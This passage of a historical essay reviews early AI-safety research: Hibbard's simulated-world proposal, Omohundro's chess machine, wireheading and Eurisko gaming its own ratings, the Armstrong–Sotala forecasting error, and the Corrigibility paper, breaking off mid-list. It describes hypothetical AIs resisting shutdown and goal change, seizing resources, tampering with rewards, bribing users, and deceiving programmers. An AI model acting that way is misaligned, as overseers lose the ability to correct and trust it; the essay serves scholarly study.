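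*Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard's other AGI-12 paper, puts the same learning agent to a more modest use, with its model serving as a simulated world. Designers place a proposed AI in that world, let it run to a fixed end date, and then explore the result on a display like Google Earth. The simulation shows the future that the AI expects to best satisfy its utility function, so designers can see what that function rewards even if the forecast is inaccurate.

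Hibbard worried that an AI inside the simulation might bribe its users by offering to work for them in the real world if they tampered with the simulation in its favour. He therefore set its utility to zero after the end date and told users not to look until the run had finished, but he did not claim that this solved the problem. This is the more useful of his two proposals because nobody has to agree in advance on how to average human preferences, and a bad design would show up in the simulation first, though it still depends on the surrogates.

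### The chess machine

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, argued that a harmless goal does little to make an AI safe. He had made the argument in earlier talks, using the example of a chess robot. In his slides *Minds Making Minds* (2011), the robot's utility is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. The robot will resist being switched off, because it would then win no more games. It will try to acquire more computing power so that it can play better, and more copies of itself so that it can play more games. It will also resist a change of goal, such as to playing checkers, because it would then play less chess. According to *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller's introduction to the special issue, Omohundro took the example as far as "breaking into computers and robbing banks".

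Ordinary chess programs do none of this. They search board positions and have no model of an off switch or a bank. Omohundro's conclusions apply to an agent that models the wider world, plans far ahead and always gains from more chess. He answered this objection by arguing that military and economic pressure would lead designers to build systems that behave increasingly like his ideal agent. That is a prediction about designers, which the mathematics of rational choice can't establish.

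In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) wanted engineers to build AI systems with mathematical proofs of their safety. They would start with very limited systems that they could prove safe, then use these to model human values and to prove the safety of somewhat more powerful successors, repeating this until the restrictions were no longer necessary. He compared the method to building a stone arch, which needs a wooden frame to hold it up until it is complete. He also thought society would have to detect dangerous systems early, perhaps through pervasive surveillance, though he hoped AI could limit the surveillance to precisely defined kinds of behaviour.

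A proof, however, covers only what its author has defined. Engineers can prove that a program never writes to a certain part of memory. To prove that it never harms anyone, they would need a formal definition of harm and an accurate model of the world, and Omohundro's early, limited systems would have to help supply both. Hibbard faced the same circularity and tried to avoid it with his surrogates. In later work with the physicist Max Tegmark, which Downes summarised, Omohundro proposed starting with problems that are easier to specify, such as provable cybersecurity. This answers part of the objection by postponing the hardest definitions.

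### Whether a machine would keep its goals

Hibbard and Omohundro expected a sufficiently rational agent to protect its utility function. Yampolskiy disputed this in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, a paper about wireheading. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever for pleasure and neglected food and water. A machine wireheads when it raises its own score directly instead of doing the work the score should measure.

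Yampolskiy's two historical examples come from Eurisko, a program Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could rewrite its own rules. Lenat sometimes found it idle in the morning. It had come to rate avoiding errors as highly as making discoveries, and it could avoid all errors by doing nothing. In the second example, Eurisko produced a rule that added itself to the list of rules responsible for successful results, and so received a very high rating without contributing anything.

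The usual reply was that a more intelligent system would recognize that tampering with its measure of success doesn't achieve its goals. A chess machine could increase its count of games won without playing, but it would judge that action by its present utility function, which assigns value to winning games. It would predict fewer wins and leave the counter alone. Yudkowsky made the same point with the example of Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to die and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Hibbard proposed defining utility over the agent's model of the world, so that the agent would gain nothing from false observations.

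Yampolskiy answered that Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, whereas a real agent has to guess. If it judges the effects of changes to itself correctly 99% of the time, one change in a hundred will be a mistake, and a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second will go wrong almost as soon as it starts running.

The last step does not follow, because few of those decisions would be about self-modification, and a cautious agent could refuse any change it did not understand. A weaker version of the argument still holds. The proofs of goal preservation assume that the agent evaluates each change correctly, but even rare errors add up over a long life. If an agent is 99% accurate and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of evaluating a hundred changes without a mistake, and about one chance in 23,000 of evaluating a thousand.

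In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replied to this kind of worry by arguing that an agent with a bad model of the world will have much simpler accidents first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer can come to harm even with a sound utility function. That is true, but an agent can learn from most simple accidents, while an agent that has damaged its own utility function may no longer have a reason to repair it.

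All sides accepted that agents that simply maximise a reward signal will tamper with that signal. Everitt and Hutter were still working on this problem two years after the special issue came out, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their proposal, the agent treats reward as evidence about what it should value, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper.

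Yampolskiy also discussed machines that carry out an order too literally. A machine told to make everyone happy could kill everyone, since nobody would then be unhappy. He suggested an unambiguous artificial language might help, but he also thought the chance of a critical mistake rises steeply as an order becomes more formal, which undermines the suggestion.

Ben Goertzel tried to build goal preservation into a system's structure. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, described a design that engineers could wrap around different AI systems and gave an "informal but careful argument" that it might keep its initial goals while becoming much more intelligent. The steps are easier to follow in what looks like an earlier version. Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, a post on his own blog, divided the AI into parts:

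- A goal evaluator, which stands outside the system, says how well any possible future would fulfil the goal.
- A predictor estimates which future a new operating program would bring about, and a fixed tester checks the predictor against past records.
- A searcher looks for better programs, and a fixed controlling program installs the one with the best expected result.

The goal includes keeping this arrangement in place. A friend of Goertzel's compared the evaluator to a traditional Chinese parent who keeps reminding a child of its original goals, which gave the post its title. Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its structure if the evaluator worked properly and nobody interfered with the hardware.

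Goertzel recognized the main objection himself. As the world changes, the evaluator has to update the details of the goal while preserving its spirit, which is "a very subjective thing". The design preserves the goal the system was given but does not ensure that the goal is good, which Goertzel considered the really hard problem. He thought that preserving a formally defined goal would be fairly easy if the system could not rewrite certain parts of itself.

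Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, pointed out that an AI might gain by changing its utility function, rather than preserving it, if others could partly observe that function. A machine that visibly cares about keeping promises is a better partner in a bargain, and one that visibly doesn't respond to threats is a poor target for blackmail. Omohundro excluded such cases in his slides by assuming that the agent's mind is outside its environment, so nobody else can react to it. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, allowed for gradual change as an alternative to fixed goals.

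### Teaching, programming or deducing morality

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, rejected Hibbard's division between learning and acting. They argued that no model of the world is ever complete, because new people with unknown values are always being born. They also thought that the learning did not have to be perfectly safe, because an "infant" AI cannot set itself a dangerous goal until it has a model of the world that can express that goal. They concluded that an AI's values and abilities should grow together.

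In their design, people give the AI rewards early on, and the AI works out which states of the world the rewards were about. It then values those states for themselves, so seizing the reward channel would gain it little. They compared this to raising children, whom parents teach largely by appealing to values the children already have. The AI would also model the people around it as agents and adopt the values it found in them.

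They tested part of the idea in a small artificial world with one dangerous state. During an early period, the agent received its ordinary rewards, which did not reflect the danger, and "social" rewards that did. They then stored the values it had learned, stopped the social rewards, randomly changed the ordinary ones, and measured how often the agent still moved into the dangerous state. They concluded that the approach was feasible. But the experiment tested whether early lessons would last. It could not test the failure that had prompted the design, because the agent had no reward channel to seize.

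Potapov and Rodionov's criticism of Hibbard is only partly fair, since he had discussed regular relearning and the birth of new people, though he offered no solution. Their own plan depends on the assumption that an AI's abilities never develop faster than its values. An AI that learned to deceive its teachers before it learned to care about them would break that assumption. Potapov and Rodionov admitted that they had no theoretical proof of safety.

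In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) doubted that any method of giving machines moral principles could guarantee good behaviour. He traced the limits to the nature of ethics, the finite computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world. The nature of ethics is the most fundamental limit, because people's moral principles conflict, as when telling the truth would expose someone to danger, and a faster computer would not resolve the conflict. He added that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good results for society. For instance, a perfectly obedient and scrupulous machine might belong to only a few people.

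This argument sets too high a standard, because no safety measure offers a guarantee, and Brundage accepted that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations. His case is strongest against anyone who relies on machine ethics alone. It also bears on Omohundro's programme, because a proof that a machine follows certain principles is useful only to the extent that the principles are good.

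András Kornai, who worked on language technology, took the opposite view. He relied on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. In rough outline, Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as worth pursuing. Nobody can pursue a purpose without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must claim a right to its own. Its only ground for the claim is that it acts for purposes. Other agents do too, so it must grant them the same right or contradict itself. Kornai reasoned that a general AI would be at least as rational and autonomous as people, so the argument would bind it too, provided that someone could show formally that Gewirth was right.

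That is a demanding condition. A chess machine may need electricity and act to secure it without believing that anyone owes it electricity, and if it never claims a right for itself, it can deny rights to others without contradiction. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Muehlhauser summarised in *Three new papers on AI risk*, is a further difficulty. If more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, as the thesis holds, a machine could follow every line of Gewirth's proof and have no motive to act on it. If Kornai is right, Omohundro's chess machine would not rob banks once it was rational enough. Omohundro's argument seems safer to plan around, since it does not depend on proving a disputed theory of ethics.

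The sociologist Ted Goertzel wrote the only article on how AI would develop. According to Müller, Goertzel argued that most progress so far had come from specialised systems, but that for at least the next decade, and more likely the next 25 years, further progress would depend increasingly on research into general intelligence. In the article just before his, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that famous predictions about AI had a poor record.

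### Copied brains

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considered a different route to AI, scanning a brain in detail and running a working copy of it as software. Researchers would probably copy animals first, and nobody knows whether such a copy could suffer. Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of a virtual animal by comparison with the real one. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, "the same cruel impulse is present" in pinching its copy's simulated tail.

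This doesn't require a theory of consciousness, but if copies feel nothing, strict rules for them could needlessly delay the replacement of living laboratory animals with virtual ones. The analogy may also understate suffering, because a faulty copy could suffer in ways that no healthy mouse does. Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox took a much harder line in another 2012 paper, calling it misguided to assign rights to all intelligent machines. The two positions are compatible if brain copies are a special case, but someone would have to explain what makes them special. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, a later paper, argues that anyone who denies two beings equal consideration must point to a relevant difference between them.

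Sandberg's question also applies to Hibbard's design. Hibbard's acting agent would show countless possible futures to simulated people detailed enough to answer as the originals would. If a copied mouse might suffer, these simulated people might too, and some of the futures would be horrible. Hibbard called his design "intrusive and manipulative", but he was thinking of real people and did not discuss the simulated ones.

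Carl Shulman's talk, "Could We Use Untrustworthy Human Brain Emulations to Make Trustworthy Ones", was also about copied brains. Its title raises the problem of controlling them, whereas Sandberg's article is about their welfare. These concerns conflict, because Sandberg's principle would restrict repeatedly altering and testing copies until they became trustworthy. Muehlhauser had expected the paper to appear in the same journal in 2013, but it never did, so the special issue left out Shulman's side of the subject.

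### How many of the papers began on a forum

The forecasting article is the only one of these twelve pieces whose central idea is known to have come from a forum post. The other eleven are Hibbard's two papers, eight other articles from the special issue and Shulman's talk.

Several of the ideas are older than LessWrong, which opened in 2009. Omohundro had published his argument about drives in the proceedings of the first AGI conference in 2008. He knew people in the forum's circle and thanked Bostrom, Shulman, Tallinn and Michael Vassar, among others, for discussions, but those conversations did not give him the idea. *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (Goertzel 2008) also discussed machines whose goals drift. Goertzel's 2010 post is more closely connected to LessWrong because it takes up a problem he credits to Yudkowsky, but he published it on a personal blog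 and proposed his own solution.

Of these papers, Yampolskiy's article is the closest to LessWrong. He cited a LessWrong post on wireheading, the site's wiki and Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes for examples and for part of his discussion of literal-minded machines. He mainly argued that rational agents might wirehead, against a view common in the LessWrong circle that they would not. He took that view mostly from conference papers and personal websites. Hibbard's public dialogue with Muehlhauser helped prompt his two papers, but their technical basis was his own earlier article on utility functions and Hutter's framework.

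The others had less connection with the forum. Sandberg worked at FHI, but no forum post is known to be the source of his article, Brundage's or Ted Goertzel's. Kornai's came from a Hungarian research group in language technology, according to SZTAKI's *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (2013). Shulman's case is the least clear, because he may well have discussed the idea online first, but no earlier post is known.

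Potapov and Rodionov, who worked in Russia and France, built on their own machine learning research, but they also knew the circle's work. They cited Yudkowsky's and Dewey's papers from the 2011 AGI conference, Hibbard's from 2012 and a survey that Sotala had helped to write, but no forum posts. For these two researchers, at least, the conference papers had the effect Muehlhauser hoped papers would have.

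## A forecasting result from forum post to journal, and the error found in 2016

The forecasting article has the best-documented history of the Oxford papers. Armstrong posted its main results on LessWrong in August 2012, published them with Sotala in a conference volume that autumn, spoke on the subject at AGI-Impacts in December, and later published them in the special issue that Müller edited. One of the results rested on a misread spreadsheet column, a mistake nobody explained publicly until May 2016.

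### The database

The Singularity Institute paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search for published predictions about AI, and Sotala sorted what they found into categories. The resulting database held 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

Few people had given dates that could be compared directly, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He set out his rules in *AI timeline predictions*, his LessWrong post of 17 August 2012. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a poll of experts. If someone had predicted only a childlike AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged, because the list had about equal numbers of each. He had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years" from their context.

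More than a third of the predicted dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong also compared 62 "experts" with 33 "amateurs", such as journalists and writers, and found very little difference between their predictions. One reader concluded that, if the analysis was sound, all such predictions were noise.

Five days later Armstrong put the spreadsheet online. In the accompanying post, *AI timeline prediction data*, he encouraged readers to make their own estimates of the dates, using a copy without his, and to decide on their rules beforehand. He also disclosed that the list included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207. He had counted it as a non-expert's and no longer stood by it.

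### Why experts might do badly

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, turned these results into a paper for the proceedings of Beyond AI, a conference in Pilsen in the Czech Republic. They distinguished four types of prediction: dated milestones, conditional scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field or about what some approach to AI can do. They also classified the methods that people use to reach a prediction:

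- A causal model works out what will happen from known causes, as physics does.
- A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is the usual example.
- The outside view groups AI with other cases and assumes that it will follow the same pattern.
- A philosophical argument tries to show that AI is impossible, or that someone must solve a certain problem first.
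- Expert authority asks the audience to trust a specialist's judgement beyond what the stated argument supports.
- Non-expert authority relies on the opinion of someone without relevant expertise, such as a journalist or a physicist.

Armstrong and Sotala used a table from James Shanteau, who had studied when expertise works, to judge how far to trust the experts. Experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and on problems they can divide into parts and analyse objectively. Predicting AI has almost none of these features. Feedback is slow, for example, because someone who predicts human-level AI in 30 years will probably retire before learning whether the prediction was right.

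Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". A manager can estimate how long a large but familiar job will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was still open when they wrote. Forecasting AI from Moore's law treats it as grind, and they complained that forecasters often failed to show that no new insight was needed.

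The data seemed to confirm Armstrong and Sotala's pessimism. Predicted dates were commonly fifty years apart. Predictions clustered 16 to 25 years ahead among both the supposed experts (21 of 62, or 34%) and the supposed non-experts (13 of 33, or 39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be "no such thing as an 'AI expert'" when it came to predicting dates.

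They rejected one popular explanation, the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

### Five famous predictions

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), written for the special issue, kept this framework, briefly summarised the forecasting data and added five case studies. The three would have liked comments from LessWrong before submitting the article, but tight deadlines meant they could post the material only afterwards, as Armstrong explained in *AI prediction case study 1*.

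Their first case was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name. Its organisers expected ten researchers to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. The organisers, who included Claude Shannon and Marvin Minsky, had practical experience of computing and had divided the problem sensibly, but they were badly wrong. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy and predicted that its early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties. Armstrong and his co-authors judged him largely right, although he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit.

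These two cases are awkward for the framework, because anyone applying it at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus. The article acknowledges this and concludes that its tests provide only weak evidence about who is likely to be right.

The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. He argued that a computer could likewise behave like a person and understand nothing. His argument seems to yield no predictions, since he set no limit on what the computer could do, so Armstrong and his colleagues drew predictions from the intuitions behind it. One was that programmers who gave their symbols names like "block" and "pick up" would overestimate what their programs understood, and that their approach would fail. Armstrong's team counted this as correct because symbolic AI had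 declined. Searle might not have accepted the prediction as his, so it is doubtful whether he deserves the credit.

The study of Ray Kurzweil used the most evidence. Armstrong and his colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements. Nine volunteers assessed these in random order, allowing each until 2011 to come true. Of 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers could not classify the rest. Armstrong and his colleagues thought 42% impressive for such specific claims. But Kurzweil had scored himself much higher in his own reviews, at 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147, so they advised readers to pay more attention to his model of exponential progress in computing than to his judgement.

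They ended with Omohundro's 2008 argument about the chess machine. They accepted that an AI could develop a drive to acquire resources and protect itself, but said that he needed further assumptions to show that it probably would. Many people do not want to become more powerful or more rational. An AI that did not already maximise a utility function might also refuse to start, in case it lost values that it could not yet put into words. They still considered his ideal agent a useful simplified model, like the supply and demand curves used in economics. This seems fairer than accepting the whole argument or dismissing it because ordinary chess programs do not seek resources or protect themselves.

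When Armstrong posted a preprint on LessWrong in June 2014, a reader objected to the choice of cases because experts who are spectacularly wrong become famous, as do outsiders who turn out to be right, while a cautious forecast from the 1960s would be forgotten. Armstrong called the point "very valid" but replied that polls, which avoid this bias, also show overconfidence. The five famous cases illustrate how predictions go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

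### The misread column

Katja Grace of AI Impacts had used the database extensively in her own work on forecasts. As far as she could remember, she had looked for a column separating experts from non-experts and couldn't find one. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she worked out what had probably happened.

Sotala had used eight columns to record how people arrived at their predictions. Six matched the methods in the conference paper, and the other two were "restatement" and "unclear". He had marked 62 predictions as resting on "expert authority", leaving 33, the same numbers as the paper's experts and non-experts. Someone had misread this column, which recorded the type of argument, as showing whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong's first LessWrong post already contained the mistake, so it was made before any academic review.

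An AI researcher who simply stated a date was counted as an expert, but so could a journalist be who relied on what researchers had said. An AI researcher who argued from a model could be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec were each in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were among the non-experts.

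The mistake did limited damage because the column had some connection with expertise. Grace noticed only about ten obviously misplaced entries among the 95, though she had other doubts about thirty more. The comparison could no longer support the claim that experts and non-experts predict alike, though the claim could still be true.

Grace did not have time to classify everyone and repeat the analysis, so she published a partial replacement from Armstrong with her post. It uses four groups of predictors and shows how many of their predictions fell within each of two ranges.

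| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups look different, but they are very small. The percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, in which case the 13% for "others" is a single prediction. If those sizes are right, 37% of predictions by experts (both kinds of AI researcher) and 35% of those by non-experts (everyone else) fall in the 10–25 year range. On that measure the original claim would still hold, but only because combining the groups hides the gap between AGI researchers and the rest of the field.

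That gap also appears in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which cut the database from 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, poll results and some other entries. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who make public statements also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. The choice of experts therefore affects a forecast considerably, and AGI-12 had brought together the more optimistic ones.

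### What survives the correction

In a reply also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala wrote that he was embarrassed by the mistake but that the paper's overall conclusion still held. His reasons were that experts disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the psychological research implied that expertise in this area would be hard to acquire.

Sotala is right about the disagreement and the psychology, neither of which depends on the column. But *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) points out that individual forecasts can be wrong by decades while the whole set remains informative. The failed predictions are weaker evidence, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so this group was bound to contain few long-range forecasts. Many of the recent predictions have not been tested. A forecast made in 2012 for 16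 to 25 years ahead is for 2028 to 2037.

The cluster does not depend on who counts as an expert, since 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. It looks less marked in Armstrong's later figures, where the same percentage is spread over 10 to 25 years, though he used edited data and a slightly different measure. AI Impacts considered the evidence for such a cluster weak and saw little sign that any bias had caused it. The rejection of the Maes-Garreau law holds up better, since people's ages in the edited data had almost no correlation with how far ahead they expected AI.

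### Who could have caught it

The referees for Beyond AI could have found the mistake, because the paper linked to the spreadsheet. But Armstrong and Sotala wrote that they had marked each prediction as "expert" or "non-expert", and nothing in their text or graphs contradicted this. A referee would have had to open the spreadsheet and look for a column with these labels to find that it was missing, and few referees do that. AGI-Impacts had chosen Armstrong's talk from an abstract, so its reviewers had even less to check.

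According to its listed dates, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* was received by the journal on 28 March 2013, accepted four weeks later and published online in April 2014. The article refers to the conference paper for the details of the method, so an editor could reasonably have assumed that earlier referees had checked them. The authors' version, dated 20 May 2014, repeats the claim that there is "no evidence that expert predictions differ from those of non-experts". It adds that the two groups' dates had standard deviations of 26 and 27 years, figures that presumably depend on the same column.

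The co-authors divided the work, so the person who knew what the column meant was not the one describing the results, which probably made the mistake harder to notice. When Armstrong announced the article on LessWrong, a co-author, evidently Sotala, replied that he had helped classify the predictions but had little to do with the writing.

The forum's readers also missed the error, though they came close. In November 2012, in the LessWrong thread on *How We're Predicting AI*, one commenter thought the criticism of experts was the weakest part of the paper. Another, who had worked with the data, called the comparison between experts and non-experts a little misleading because many non-experts seemed to have based their predictions on what experts said. Such reliance on experts was one of the two things the "expert authority" column recorded. Someone, apparently Armstrong, replied that he remembered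 it differently but would bear the point in mind, and neither of them seems to have gone back to the spreadsheet.

The mistake was eventually found because the data were public, and Sotala was proud that he and Armstrong had shared them. But the spreadsheet had been online for nearly three years before AI Impacts called the finding "in doubt" on a page dated June 2015. Grace's full explanation came almost a year after that, because she had hoped to redo the analysis. Armstrong had invited readers to check his dates, which he knew involved guesswork, but nobody had a particular reason to check the categories until Grace needed them for something else.

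This one case favours open data over refereeing, but the comparison is unfair to referees. When referees catch a mistake, the author corrects it before publication and outsiders rarely hear of it, so nobody knows how many other errors referees removed from these papers. The case does show that a referee who sees only the manuscript can't be expected to catch a mistake in the coding of the data.

Corrections also appeared more readily in informal sources than in the journal. The Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter now has a note about the error above its summary of the conference paper. Sotala added a warning below the conference paper in his list of publications, *Academic Papers*, but none below the journal article. The journal seems not to have published a correction, and Müller reprinted the article in his 2016 book *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

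## The first AAAI workshop on AI and ethics, Austin, January 2015

On 25 January 2015, several authors from the Oxford conferences presented their work at Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, a one-day workshop at the annual AAAI conference in Austin, Texas. The audience was more mixed than at Oxford, where nearly everyone already took general AI seriously. Five of the fourteen published papers were about AI risk, including "Corrigibility", which discusses how to build a machine that would let people switch it off. The other nine covered subjects such as robots, jobs or teaching.

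### What AAAI required of a workshop

AAAI held its workshops at the start of the conference, on 25 and 26 January. According to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI workshop series* (Albrecht, Beck and colleagues, 2015), there were sixteen that year, on subjects from computer poker to public health. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher based in Australia, edited the papers from the ethics workshop and was evidently its main organiser. AAAI asked for three or four organisers per workshop, so he probably had co-organisers. Walsh wrote none of the fourteen papers, whereas three of the five organisers named in the AGI-Impacts call had papers in the special issue.

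AAAI left the choice of papers to each workshop's organisers. Its call for proposals, *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Wong, 2014), described workshops as an "informal setting" for 25 to 65 people, whom the organisers would invite on the basis of their submissions. The call does not require outside referees or a minimum number of reviews. Authors had until 14 October 2014 to submit, the organisers had a month to decide, and final versions were due eleven days later. AAAI also offered to refer rejected main-track papers to the workshops.

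Organisers could still recruit referees, and Walsh may have done so. Nobody seems to have published how many papers the ethics workshop rejected, so its selectivity is unknown. FHI's copy of one accepted paper, by Armstrong, has different names for the same two utility functions in neighbouring lines. Close refereeing usually removes such slips, but the copy may predate the final version.

The main track was much larger. Morris, Koenig and colleagues (2015) reported in *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* that it received 1,991 submissions, 40% more than the previous record, and accepted 539 (27%). The programme committee had 974 ordinary and 89 senior members. AGI-Impacts had accepted almost the same share, 28%, after reading only abstracts, so the two rates are weak evidence of which meeting was harder to get into.

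AAAI Press published the workshop papers as Technical Report WS-15-02. The report is a collection by many authors, unlike FHI's technical reports. It has an ISBN and a respected publisher, but it is separate from the conference proceedings, and its papers had not passed the main track's review. A reader who sees only "AAAI 2015" in a list of publications could easily miss the difference.

AAAI had its own reasons for wanting such a workshop. Its call for proposals particularly encouraged interdisciplinary ones and ruled out topics that already had regular meetings. The conference also included a tutorial on AI and unemployment, invited talks on the future of AI and a debate on autonomous weapons. FHI had created AGI-Impacts, but researchers from MIRI and FHI did not have to create this venue.

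### The fourteen papers

The computer science bibliography dblp lists all fourteen, with their authors, under *AAAI Workshop*. They fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Robot ethics (2) | Dennis, Fisher and Winfield on verifying a robot's ethical behaviour; Collart and three others on people and robots facing ethical conflicts |
| Machine ethics (4) | Anderson and Anderson on learning principles from cases; Belloni and eighteen others on conflicts between ethical rules; Guerini, Pianesi and Stock on persuasive lies; Hunter on keeping secrets |
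| Employment (1) | Brundage on work, education and leisure |
| Teaching (1) | Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei on using science fiction to teach AI ethics |
| AI risk (5) | Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky; Armstrong; Sotala; Hibbard; Tegmark |
| Other (1) | Seitzer, "When Robots Play Dice", whose subtitle mentions burning books |

Robot ethics and machine ethics overlap, but the five risk papers are easier to separate from the rest. All except the one by the physicist Tegmark had an author with ties to MIRI or FHI. Armstrong, Sotala, Hibbard and Brundage had all contributed to the Oxford meetings or the special issue.

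Louise Dennis, who presented the paper on verifying robots, described the day on a University of Liverpool web page titled *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*. Nearly all the talks on ethical dilemmas used the example of a runaway train that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Speakers asked whether it matters if a computer makes the choice, and whether a computer advising a person may lie about who is on the track. Michael and Susan Anderson considered a more ordinary case, a patient who stops taking medication. They wanted a machine to use ethicists' decisions to learn when to tell a health worker.

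Dennis and her co-authors put an ethical filter on top of a robot's other decision-making. In an earlier experiment by Winfield, a robot could choose to collide with a person to stop them from falling into a hole. The filter removed every option that avoided the collision, because each of those led to the fall. The Liverpool group then used model checking, a technique that examines all the states a program can reach, to prove that the filter worked as the programmer intended. The audience questioned whether a separate layer could cope with more complicated situations. Many of them preferred a single utility function that covers ethics and everything else.

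That preference gave the MIRI and FHI authors some common ground with the other participants, since their papers also assumed agents with utility functions. But unlike the Liverpool proof, which concerned an existing filter, the risk papers were about machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

Some of the risk papers took up older problems. Sotala's "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI" approached safety through the concepts a machine learns. An instruction to protect people's well-being, for example, is only as safe as the machine's concept of well-being. Hibbard's "Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption" returned to wireheading and considered agents that interfere with whatever produces their rewards.

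Tegmark presented Friendly AI, an old Singularity Institute term, as a challenge for physics. Physics describes the world as particles and fields, and words such as "person" and "harm" do not appear in its equations. Anyone who wants to give a machine a goal in exact physical terms has to define such words using particles and fields.

### What makes a machine corrigible

When a program misbehaves, its makers can stop it and rewrite it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong asked what would happen if the program were intelligent enough to prevent this. The first three worked at MIRI.

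Like Omohundro's chess machine, an agent usually has a reason to resist a change of goal, even if it discovers that its programmers meant to give it a different utility function. Knowing what they wanted gives it no reason to cooperate, and it may hide the mismatch or behave as they wish until it is too powerful for them to correct.

Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

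- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

They considered two obvious remedies and rejected both. One is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist when the programmers tried to stop it from drugging everyone, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

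This example shows that one kind of uncertainty is inadequate, but dismissing uncertainty in general needs a stronger argument. The question came up again at AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* in 2017, which lists a talk called "The Off Switch".

The other remedy is to add penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the off button. The agent would still gain by misleading its programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the definition of "deception" did not cover. Soares and colleagues thought it a mistake to build a machine that searches for ways to harm its programmers, even if they expect the search to fail. They compared this to taking a toaster design that would burn the bread and adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. They wanted an agent that had no incentive to resist its programmers.

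### A button and two utility functions

To make the problem precise, they reduced it to an agent with a shutdown button. They did not expect anyone to use their equations to install such a button on a real system. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and so the easiest to model.

The model has three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The programmers have written two utility functions. The normal function, N, is their first attempt at describing what they want, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown function, S, gives a high score for shutting down and a low one for anything else. The task is to combine N and S into one utility function that meets five conditions:

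1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
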